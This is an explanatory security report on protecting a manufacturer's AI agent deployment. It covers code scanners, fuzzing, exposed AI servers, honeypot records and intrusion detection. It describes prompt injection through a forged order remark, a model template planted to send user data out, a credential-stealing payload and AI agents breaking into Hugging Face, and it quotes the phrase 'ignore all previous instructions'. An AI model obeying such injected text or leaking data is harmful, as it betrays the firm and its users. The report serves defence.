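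*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to check package names earlier, while the model is generating them. But once an attacker has registered a name, it will pass any check that only confirms the package exists. The manufacturer can also look up the package's creation date and any malware reports, and have a person approve packages that are only a few months old. An attacker could register a name and wait, but the delay gives other users time to report the package.

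## What static analysis finds and what it misses

Static analysis means checking code for flaws without running it. Many companies run a static analyser, or scanner, on every proposed code change, and the manufacturer could do the same with the price-import script before a programmer merges it. Scanners are well suited to finding some flaws, such as SQL injection, but other flaws leave nothing in the code for a scanner to find. This is partly why one scanner, CodeQL, found anywhere from none to 90% of the flaws in published tests.

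### Following a value from source to sink

Scanners usually find SQL injection through taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. Suppose the manufacturer adds a web page where suppliers can edit the description of a part, and the agent writes these four lines of Python for it:

```python
text = request.form["description"]
label = text.strip()
command = "UPDATE parts SET description = '" + label + "' WHERE id = 7"
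db.execute(command)
```

The analyser has a list of sources, the places where outside data enters a program. Web forms are on the list, so it marks `text` as tainted. In the second line, `strip` only removes spaces at the ends, so `label` is tainted too. The third line builds `command` by joining `label` to fixed text, so the taint carries over to `command`. The last line passes `command` to `execute`, which is on the analyser's list of sinks, the operations where tainted data can do harm.

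Before reporting a problem, the analyser looks for a sanitizer, a step that makes the data harmless. Converting the text to a whole number would count, because a number can't contain a quotation mark. These lines have no sanitizer, so the analyser reports the whole path from the form to the database. The usual fix is to pass the description as a separate, second argument of `execute`. The rule doesn't count that argument as a sink, so the analyser no longer reports the path.

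The same method finds other flaws that have a source and a sink. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked seven AI tools for a web page that returns an image by name. Gemini's version passed the visitor's text straight to the function that opens files, so a visitor could request the server's password file. CodeQL reported the flaw. The version from IBM's watsonx used a function that could only open files in the image folder, and CodeQL raised no alert.

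Taint analysis depends heavily on its lists. If they include web forms but not files as sources of untrusted input, the analyser will miss the same SQL injection in the import script, which reads price lists from disk. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that incomplete descriptions of library functions hampered both traditional scanners and newer ones built on language models. Detection improved substantially when the tools had precise descriptions for the project they were scanning.

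### A flaw with no path to report

Now suppose the page lets suppliers change their prices:

```python
part = int(request.form["part"])
price = Decimal(request.form["price"])
db.execute("UPDATE parts SET price = ? WHERE id = ?", (price, part))
```

This code has no SQL injection vulnerability, because it converts both values to numbers and passes them separately from the command. But it doesn't check who owns the part. A logged-in supplier can enter the number of a competitor's bearing and set its price to €900. The secure version adds the condition `AND supplier = ?` to the command and fills in the logged-in supplier's number.

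Data takes the same path from the form to the database in both this code and the secure version, so a rule that reported the path would flag both. This code lacks a condition that the secure version has, but nothing in these three lines indicates that the condition is necessary. The same code would be correct on a page for the manufacturer's own buyers, who may change any price.

The manufacturer could write its own rule that every update to the `parts` table must include the supplier's number. A scanner can enforce this, but someone first has to know the rule is needed and list the exceptions.

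General rule sets leave many such gaps. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses the tasks targeted, including missing authentication. It had no query for three of the six. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for them instead, because a scanner without a rule for a flaw reports nothing even when the flaw is present.

### Patterns, data flow and proof

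Taint analysis is one kind of data-flow analysis, which tracks how values move through a program. CodeQL does this by turning the code into a database and running queries on it, and it can follow a value from one function into another.

Semgrep and Bandit, two free scanners, rely mostly on simple pattern rules, which compare the structure of the code with a list of risky forms, such as a call to an unsafe file parser. These rules run quickly and work on fragments of a program, but they raise the same alarm whether the file comes from a stranger or from the company's own build system.

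Solver-based analysis turns a question about the code into a formula, and a program called a solver checks whether any input satisfies it. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used the solver Z3 on C code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². Z3 checks whether any n makes the result of 4n smaller than n, and it can return n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program would reserve room for one integer and then write more than a billion.

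The proof applies to the formula, which may leave out part of the program. Blain and Noiseux let n take any 32-bit value, but if the calling code rejects every n above 1,000, the function never receives the dangerous input. Most current computers also do this multiplication in 64 bits, so a positive 32-bit n can't make it wrap around.

### Why every analyser makes mistakes

No amount of engineering can remove all of a scanner's errors. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, for every program if the answer is yes for some and no for others. One such question is whether a supplier's text can reach the database as a command.

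For any harmless program P, we can build a new program that runs P and then the four vulnerable lines above. The new program is vulnerable exactly when P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches those lines. A perfect analyser could therefore tell whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs, so a perfect analyser cannot exist.

An analyser that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, and its designers can choose which errors to favour. They can have it raise an alarm whenever it can't rule out a flaw, which will flag some safe code, or only when there is strong evidence of one, which will miss some flaws. They could also let it sometimes give no answer, as solvers do when they run out of time, but the firm then has to decide what to do with the code.

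The theorem doesn't determine how many errors a scanner makes on the code people actually write, so it can't explain a low test score. It also has little to do with the missing ownership check, because even a perfect analyser would need someone to specify which supplier may change which price.

### Why the measurements disagree

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Each program's task targeted one weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. CodeQL flagged 34% of those vulnerable programs, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of them, and 52% of its flags were correct. Together the two scanners found about 58%, only slightly more than Semgrep alone.

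Blain and Noiseux reported much worse results for static analysis. Their solver identified flaws in 90 of 250 programs. Semgrep and Bandit flagged two of the 90, in both cases because those programs also contained a risky function for joining text. CodeQL flagged none.

CodeQL did far better in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which tests ways to alter a model so it writes safer code. The researchers scored the results with CodeQL, checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 37 of them.

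The recall of static analysis can vary widely between benchmarks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for three benchmarks. Recall was 4% on one benchmark and 94% on another.

| Study | Programs | How the study identified flaws | Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
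| Firouzi and Ghafari | Python, by GPT-4o | Human reviewers | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Python, by GPT-4o | Human reviewers | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Mostly C, by five models | Solver | Semgrep and Bandit | 2% | not measured |
| Blain and Noiseux | Mostly C, by five models | Solver | CodeQL | 0% | not measured |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Python and C/C++, by small open models | Human reviewers | CodeQL | 90.5% | 95% |
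| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus | Security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 75% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench | Live attacks | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 39% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy | Judge model | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 48% |

Much of the spread comes from which flaws each test set includes. RiskyPy includes a task only if a scanner had already flagged another model's solution to it, so high recall is almost guaranteed. Many of SecEvalPlus's flaws match no textual pattern. Blain and Noiseux's set consists mostly of arithmetic errors like the `malloc` example, which CodeQL generally reports only if it can trace the number back to an untrusted source. When a short program doesn't include the code that supplies the number, the absence of a CodeQL warning may be a missed flaw or a correct result.

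How each study determined which code was flawed matters as much. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and their company's analyser, COBALT, selected the 90 flaws, so it could not miss any of them as other scanners could. They tried to exploit seven of the findings and succeeded with six, so at least some of the flaws are real.

Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but they only had to look for one named weakness in each program. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts whether each of 50 programs had any exploitable vulnerability, and the experts agreed on only 33.

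The 90.5% recall in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' check depends on how they picked the sample. CodeQL had flagged about half of the 40 programs. One of those flags was false, and CodeQL missed two vulnerable programs, so it found 19 of 21. In the main experiment, CodeQL passed about 70% of the unaltered models' programs. If it is wrong about the same shares of flagged and unflagged programs there, 1,000 programs would include 285 vulnerable ones that it flags and 70 that it misses, for a recall of 80%. The share of unflagged programs that are vulnerable is also uncertain, because the check included only about 20 unflagged programs. That share could plausibly be as high as 32%, which would lower recall to about 56%.

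CodeQL also had an advantage in that study because the researchers used 41 queries matched to the weaknesses in their tasks, including 12 written for particular scenarios. A firm that runs a general rule set on varied code shouldn't expect the same result.

The models may matter too, although none of these studies isolates their effect. GPT-4o had already criticized and revised its code before Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers saw it, which may have removed the flaws that are easiest to find. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to complete short pieces of code.

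Precision is only informative when compared with the share of all programs that are vulnerable. On RiskyPy, 48% of the flagged programs were insecure, but so were 46% of all the working programs, so a flag was almost no help in identifying insecure code. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, 67% of the programs CodeQL flagged were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all programs, so its flags were well worth checking.

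### Unflagged code and secure code

*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) examined code that scanners had passed. Semgrep and Bandit raised no alarms for six of the nine types of weakness tested. The researchers then read 90 of those programs and found that 24 were vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that risked cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker use a web page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The scanners had also passed all 15 programs that might have contained a password written into the code, and those were secure.

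Studies that use a scanner to measure security miss the same flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers from 2025 on secure or high-quality code generation. Eight used scanners to evaluate the code, and four of those eight used no human inspection.

The effect on published rates can be large. Schreiber and Tippe used CodeQL to find that 12.1% of AI-credited files had a weakness. If CodeQL had the same precision and recall on those files as it did on GPT-4o's programs, the true share would be 12.1% × 0.67 / 0.34, or about 24%. The files came from different tools and projects, so this is only a rough correction.

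A tool's total can look right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Semgrep rated 60% of Firouzi and Ghafari's programs secure, and the reviewers rated 61% secure. The totals nearly matched because Semgrep's roughly 200 false alarms offset the roughly 200 vulnerable programs it missed.

The problem gets worse when a model uses a scanner's alarms to improve its code and the same scanner then grades the result. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' tests, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that worked and raised no alarm rose from 10% to 57%, but the share that worked and were secure, according to a judge model, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%.

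*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) measured repairs by four Claude models with CodeQL and Bandit. Review by a second model cut the number of findings by 42%, or by 57% when the review included the scanners' findings. Some of that extra reduction may come from code that no longer matches a rule but is still vulnerable. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding, so it makes sense to scan again after each repair.

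### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can analyze code without a fixed list of sources and sinks. It might detect the missing ownership check on the price page, especially if the prompt includes the rule that suppliers may change only their own prices.

Li and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, against CodeQL, Semgrep and other tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. The agents had the highest recall, although they struggled with complex code. Models also did much better than scanners on the flaws Blain and Noiseux studied. When asked to review their own code, the models identified 70 of 89 flawed programs. That test included only vulnerable programs, so it didn't measure precision.

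False alarms are a serious problem for all of these tools. Li and colleagues ran them on 24 active projects and examined 6,442 of the warnings, about 92% of which were false. The most common cause, in 3,734 cases, was a tool misclassifying a point in the program, for example by treating trusted data as untrusted. The best tool had a false-alarm rate of 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Codex did most of the labelling, although it was also one of the tools under test, and people checked a sample.

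Reviewing a whole project with a model has cost as much as $1,247.66, and the longest run took more than three days. Those extremes came from specialized tools that used older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4. Reviewing a short import script would cost far less, but a reviewer that receives only the script can't check the code that calls it.

### Models and scanners together

One way to combine a scanner with a model is to have the model discard the scanner's false alarms. In *QASecClaw* (2026), this raised Semgrep's precision on one type of flaw, unsafe file paths, from 53% to 90%, while recall fell only from 90.2% to 89.5%. For every 100 real flaws, a programmer would read about 10 false alarms instead of 80. The whole test covered about 1,800 cases and took about 122 model calls and 45 minutes.

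Filtering can also discard real flaws. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested four models on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When the models made the final decision, they discarded 11 to 18 of the bugs. In the alternative design, the model only wrote a small program that set up the conditions for the suspect code, and a conventional analyser then determined whether the error could occur there. This design removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and kept all 40 bugs.

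The models that decided for themselves had higher overall accuracy, by 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points, because most warnings were false and these models discarded more of them. A firm that chose its filter by accuracy would pick these models, even though they lose at least a quarter of the real bugs.

Models also rely too much on scanner results that mark code as safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with analyser notes, some of which were false. False notes that a missing check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often found the check in the code.

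Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate call and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The manufacturer should therefore be careful about telling a reviewing model that an earlier scan found the code safe.

A scanner can also mislead a model that is writing code. One of Semgrep's rules warns against making a server reachable from every network address, but BaxBench's instructions require this. In 79 of 83 cases, Lunghi and colleagues' models followed the warning and removed the setting, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. The server then couldn't receive requests, so attacks on it failed too.

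If a false alarm recurs, changing the scanner's rule may be better than filtering its output. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) notes that suppressing an alert affects only that place in the code and doesn't fix the underlying cause. It proposes refining the queries to account for recurring causes of false alarms, including with project-specific exceptions.

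### Security tests and fuzzing

Running the program can expose flaws that reading the code doesn't. The most direct test of the price page uses two supplier accounts. It logs in as the first supplier, tries to change the second's price and passes only if the server refuses. This test takes a few lines of code and finds the missing ownership check that taint analysis can't report. A similar test of the import script would supply a description containing a quotation mark and a harmless extra command, then check whether the database ran the command.

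Somebody has to think of each test, and passing a test is little evidence that a program is safe on other inputs. On SecEvalPlus, security tests found flaws in 62% to 87% of working programs, most of which Semgrep and Bandit had passed, but the people who wrote those tests knew which weakness each task was meant to provoke.

Fuzzing reduces the need to think of every input. A fuzzer runs a program thousands or millions of times on automatically generated inputs, often small changes to valid ones, and records any that cause a crash. Many fuzzers also keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and use them to generate more. For the import script, a fuzzer could start with a real price list and cut it short, repeat fields or insert enormous numbers.

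Fuzzing works particularly well for memory errors in C, because a tool such as AddressSanitizer can stop the program at the first invalid read or write. It works less well when a flaw causes no visible fault. For example, if a supplier changes a competitor's price, the server returns a normal success message, and the fuzzer won't detect the flaw unless someone has written a check for that case.

Fuzzers can also fail to reach the flaw. If the vulnerable code runs only when a field contains one particular 32-bit number, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. A solver can often calculate the number from the code, so the two methods complement each other.

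### Code that never reaches a merge

All of these checks need the code to be available when they run. Many firms scan code when a programmer proposes a merge, which suits the import script because it will stay in use for years. But suppose a buyer asks the agent to correct the descriptions of 300 parts. The agent writes a twenty-line script, runs it on the company's database and deletes the file. Nobody proposes a merge, so the scanner never examines the script and can't catch a flaw before it does damage.

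The manufacturer could have the program that runs the agent's loop scan each script just before execution and refuse to run it if the scanner raises a serious alarm. Lunghi and colleagues scanned more often, running Semgrep after every line that a model wrote. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash normally took 1.2 to 3.0 seconds per program, and the variant that put alarms in the prompt took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. That delay is probably tolerable for a script that changes a live database.

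An agent can pass code directly to Python without saving it, so a check triggered by saving a file would miss that code. The check has to cover every way of running code, or the sandbox has to block the ways the check doesn't cover. Keeping a copy of each script that runs would let the firm scan it later with better rules and work out what it did to the data.

The most likely fault in a temporary script is an ordinary mistake, such as updating the wrong rows, and security scanners don't look for these. The manufacturer could give these scripts a database account that can change only part descriptions, and back up the database before each run.

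## Attacks that arrive over the network

The egress allowlist doesn't control who can connect to the manufacturer's order address, and an intruder who gets in there may not need an outgoing connection to steal data. A server replies on the connection that the visitor opened, so a firewall that blocks new outgoing connections still has to let replies through. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) report an attack designed to exploit this. They recorded it on a honeypot, a decoy server with no legitimate users, which they ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026. Some visitors sent the honeypot a program that would collect its passwords and access keys and return them in the reply to the same request, so monitoring for unusual outgoing connections wouldn't have revealed the theft.

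### Which parts of a deployment accept connections

A program "listens" when it waits for connections at a network address. The manufacturer's order address is a webhook, which another company's system calls to report an event. An attacker can use it to send the agent false notices. If the program listening there has a serious flaw, the attacker may also be able to take over the program and use its database account.

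An agent gateway is the program through which people give an agent tasks and change its settings. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has one. Anyone who controls the gateway can use every account the agent can use. The gateway's control interface also stores keys for several AI services, according to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026).

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes MCP servers that accept requests from anyone but log in to the systems behind them with stored credentials. A stranger can then use the server's access to those systems without a password.

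A model endpoint runs a model and answers prompts. Ollama, a popular program for this, has no built-in login. A stranger who reaches it can use the company's computing power, delete models, or create altered ones.

Some developer tools listen only on the programmer's own machine, at an address called localhost, but a web page open in the programmer's browser can sometimes send requests there. Anthropic advises treating all requests to these tools like requests from the internet. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a related flaw in which a gateway can send its authentication token to an attacker's server while setting up a connection. Because the token also controls what the agent executes, an attacker who steals it can take control of the agent.

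### Server flaws and prompt injection

A conventional attack exploits a flaw in the software that handles a request. For example, some versions of Ollama accept a file path in place of a model's name, which lets a visitor find out which files are on the server without using the language model.

A prompt injection can succeed even when the server software works perfectly. Suppose an order notice has a valid order number, all the right fields and a remark saying that the buyer has approved every future order from this supplier. The receiving program stores the remark correctly and the agent later reads it as permission, so no update to the server software would fix the problem.

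After a prompt injection, the attacker can act only through the agent's tool calls, which the policy engine still checks. An attacker who takes over the receiving program can use its files, passwords and database account directly, without making any tool calls for the policy engine to check.

Most published flaws in agent software seem to be conventional. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 security advisories, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system they affected. Only 11 concerned the model's context, where prompt injection enters. This doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because researchers probably file advisories mainly for flaws that a developer can fix.

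### Counts of exposed servers

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found AI-related software at 267,915 public addresses in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest share was n8n, a workflow program that companies use to connect agents to other services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran a version with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher out of 10 for severity.

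Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages and found 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports more than 135,000 by 12 February. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a claim of about 500,000, while a self-published article on longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070. Censys counted 85,478 a week later, so the 500,000 figure is probably far too high.

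Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported 1,862 MCP servers on the internet, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm Bitsight had counted roughly 1,000. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reported 12,520 in April 2026, four days after Censys began scanning for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of the increase between the two Censys counts may come from the scanner finding servers that were already there.

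Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every public IPv4 address for Ollama each day for a year. They found Ollama at 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 were active on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer.

| Software | Exposed | Date in 2026 | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 113,926 | July | Hosts |
| OpenClaw | 85,478 | 7 April | Control panels |
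| MCP servers | 12,520 | 28 April | Services, at 8,758 addresses |
| Ollama | 16,059 | 13 February | Addresses answering on the default port |

An exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable. A control panel may still require a login. Censys asked MCP servers to list their tools but never ran any, so the tools with names like "run_command" that about 90 servers listed might do nothing. Censys thought that a group of 18 hosts that appeared to publish a company's production keys was probably a honeypot or a test.

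These scans also can't measure what share of MCP servers lack a login. All 119 servers that Goldberg's team checked by hand listed their tools without requiring a login, but servers that require one would be much harder to find this way. The Ollama scan has the same problem, and it also misses servers that use another port or IPv6 addresses.

### From disclosure to attack

CVE is the public catalogue of specific software vulnerabilities, and each entry's number includes a year. Three cases show that the timing of attacks relative to disclosure can vary widely.

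Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers, has a dashboard that requires no login by design. The flaw has a 2023 CVE number, and in 2024 the security firm Oligo reported a large attack campaign against Ray.

Attackers still try the Ollama file-path flaw, which has a 2024 CVE number. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) recorded a visitor that tried it along with many other known flaws. The names of the models the visitor tried to create contain what appear to be timestamps, which would mean it sent eight of these requests within about eight seconds on 18 September 2026.

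The password-collecting program in Hammouchi and Lenzini's study matched no single known CVE when it arrived. It targeted LiteLLM, a gateway to many providers' models. LiteLLM's feature for testing whether a tool is reachable starts whatever program the request names, so anyone who can reach that feature can run code on the server. A second version of the attack, which supported more cloud services, appeared three days after the first.

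The last two cases are attempts against decoys, so they don't show how many real servers attackers have broken into. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

### What honeypots record

Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information, such as which models were available. Others contained simple arithmetic problems, probably to check that a real model was answering.

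A small number of visitors tried to make the servers fetch cloud passwords, run cryptocurrency-mining software, or create a model with instructions to ask users for money. One request combined a server weakness with a prompt injection. It used the unprotected management functions to create a model whose template contained an instruction to send user data to an outside address.

Request counts can be misleading. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of the total. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, 71% of the 2,342 sources sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning services. Only three sources sent the password-collecting program, in 601 of 24,192 requests.

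The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes observations of attacks, reported repeated searches for model endpoints on a host that had none. Scanners evidently try addresses without knowing what runs there. None of these decoys imitated a private order webhook, so the manufacturer can't use the counts to predict how often attackers will target its webhook.

### Protecting the order address

The manufacturer is safest starting with no public listening addresses and adding only those it needs. Suppliers need to reach the order address, but not the agent's gateway, MCP servers or model endpoint. The receiving program can run on a separate machine and put notices in a queue for the agent to collect, so the agent's own machine doesn't have to accept connections from outside.

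Default settings need checking. Docker, a common program for running containers, makes a published port available on all of a machine's network connections unless the user specifies a particular connection. Censys reports that OpenClaw listens only locally by default, while Techzine reports the opposite.

Authentication lets a program reject unknown senders before it processes their commands. This helps against conventional attacks only if the check runs before the vulnerable code and works correctly. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers bypass OpenClaw's authentication. Researchers reported the flaw on 20 February, and the advisory appeared 38 days later, with a fix available.

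Patching closes known flaws like that one, but many operators don't do it. For each of five Ollama security fixes, Xu and colleagues examined servers running older versions and found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of exposed servers with old versions often fell anyway, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran later versions. Patching also wouldn't have helped with the LiteLLM feature until its developers changed it.

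A rate limit caps how many requests each sender can make in a given time. It slows password guessing and keeps a flood of notices from running up the agent's model bill. But some attacks need only one request, and an attacker can spread requests over many addresses.

Network segmentation divides the company's network so that each machine can reach only what it needs. This can keep an intruder who takes over the order receiver away from the payroll system, but it doesn't prevent the takeover.

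### Why a false order passes the firewall

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach the application and blocks those that match its rules. It can stop many requests that contain database commands, program code or suspicious file paths, including some that exploit flaws the vendor hasn't patched yet.

General rules can catch a new attack. Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot scanned requests for signs such as embedded code and unexpected web addresses. It flagged all 601 requests carrying the password-collecting program, though it had no rule written for that program. But the honeypot had no legitimate traffic, so the study couldn't measure how many harmless requests the scan would flag. A supplier's notice with a link to a data sheet or an encoded PDF might also look suspicious.

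Now suppose the manufacturer ordered 500 bearings, and this notice arrives:

```json
{"supplier": 218, "order": 8812, "part": "6204",
 "quantity": 5000, "unit_price": "4.70"}
```

Every field has the right type, the supplier and part exist, and the notice contains no code. The correct notice would differ only in its quantity, 500 instead of 5,000. The firewall can't tell which quantity is correct because it doesn't have the original order. A rule against quantities over 1,000 would stop this notice, but it would miss a false notice for 600 bearings and block real large orders.

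The receiving program should therefore look up order 8812 in the company's records and hold the notice if the quantity differs. This check works even if the sender has stolen a supplier's login, but not if an intruder can also change the records.

Prompt injection can pass the firewall for a similar reason. A rule can block the English phrase "ignore all previous instructions", but it would miss the French version that Elzer and colleagues also recorded. The remark about the buyer's approval contains no suspicious phrase to block.

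### When a sandbox limits the damage

A good sandbox makes these precautions less important only if it confines the program that an intruder takes over. The manufacturer's sandbox contains the commands that the agent runs, but the order receiver may run outside it.

Even if the receiver has its own sandbox, the damage depends on what the sandbox contains. The password-collecting program worked in eight stages. Three contacted other services, such as the cloud provider's password store, and a strict block on new outgoing connections would stop those. Four searched the server's own memory settings and files, and the last returned the results in the reply. The block wouldn't stop these five stages, so any password the receiver could read would still get out.

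The manufacturer can limit this loss by keeping passwords out of the receiver's sandbox. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, where the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine and each session gets a limited token that can be revoked separately. The order receiver could similarly have a database account that can only add notices to one table.

With that account, an intruder couldn't use the receiver to copy the supplier list or change prices, but could still add false notices. The sandbox has to allow this, because adding notices is the receiver's job.

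## Intrusion detection for systems that run agents

Tight limits on the order receiver reduce what an intruder can do there, but they don't reveal a break-in. To detect one, the manufacturer needs an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic or machines for signs of an attack and raises an alarm. Such a system usually leaves the response to people, so an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it.

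### What the sensors record

A network sensor watches a connection and records which addresses exchange data, when and how much. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the sensor can't read the contents unless it sits behind the point where the firm's server decrypts them. A host sensor runs on a machine and records which programs start, which files they open, who logs in and who gains new privileges. Companies often buy host sensors as part of endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which can also stop a program or cut a machine off from the network. The program that runs an agent's loop can also log tool calls and the policy engine's verdicts.

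Suppose an intruder takes over the order receiver, reads its passwords and sends them out in the reply to a web request. The network sensor records a reply much larger than usual. The host sensor records that the receiver opened a file it had never opened before. The agent's log contains no trace of this, because the agent made no tool call.

If a supplier's email instead tricks the agent into forwarding a contract, the agent's log contains the call to the mail tool and its arguments, but the host sensor records only that a program with permission to send mail did so.

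### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways to turn such records into alarms. One is signature detection, in which somebody decides in advance what an attack looks like and the software raises an alarm when it finds a match. For the LiteLLM attack, the signature might be a request to the tool-testing feature that names a program to start. Signature detection finds known attacks quickly, but it can miss new ones, and somebody has to keep the signatures up to date.

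Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. The software might learn that the order receiver opens the same six files every day and raise an alarm when it opens a seventh. This can expose a new attack, or an intruder who has logged in with a real supplier's password. However, an attacker may be able to train the software to accept hostile activity as normal, for example by introducing it gradually.

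A signature can also describe behaviour that many attacks share. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Elastic, which sells detection software, has matched each stage of that intrusion to rules it already offered, including rules for stolen credentials and for movement from one group of machines to another. This suggests a firm doesn't need a signature for every flaw. But matching rules to an attack afterwards doesn't show whether they would have triggered an alert in time, or how often they flag harmless work.

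### Why most alarms are false

Both methods struggle because attacks are rare. Suppose the manufacturer's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector flags 99% of the hostile events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.9 true alarms a day and 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

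If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, one day's alarms take about 168 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people.

This share is the detector's precision. Axelsson derives it from Bayes' theorem:

P(I|A) = P(I) · P(A|I) / [P(I) · P(A|I) + P(¬I) · P(A|¬I)]

Here I means that an event is hostile, ¬I that it is harmless, and A that the detector raises an alarm. P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile, here 0.00001. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring this rate when judging how likely an alarm is to indicate a hostile event.

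Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector flagged all 10 hostile events, that share would be only about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 9.9 a day. That is a false-alarm rate of 9.9/999,990, or about 0.001%, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

Axelsson's example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches everything and 58% if it catches 70%. He reviewed published results and found signs that at least some types of detector were far from achieving such a low rate.

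He also thought people would tolerate even fewer false alarms than this. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection at the time. More recently, testers in Anthropic's permission study refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones, which is evidence of a similar effect.

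High accuracy does not solve this problem. In the manufacturer's example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of events correctly.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and recommends analysing false alarms as thoroughly as true ones. The manufacturer might find that a nightly backup causes 300 of its 1,000 false alarms. A single exception for the backup would remove those 300 but would also hide an intruder who used the backup's account.

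### Fewer and better alarms

Grouping related records reduces the number of alarms. Axelsson's site produces 1,000,000 records a day, which become 100,000 events when he treats every ten records as one event. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cuts false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100. But grouping also reduces the 20 hostile records to two hostile events, so only about 2% of the alarms are real in either case.

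Requiring two detectors to agree can raise precision. Suppose the manufacturer investigates only events that both a network sensor and a host sensor flag, and each sensor has the rates in the first example. If their errors are independent, both will flag only one harmless event in a million. That leaves about one false alarm a day and 9.8 true ones. In practice, the errors often coincide. A new release of the agent could change both its network traffic and its use of files, and set off both sensors.

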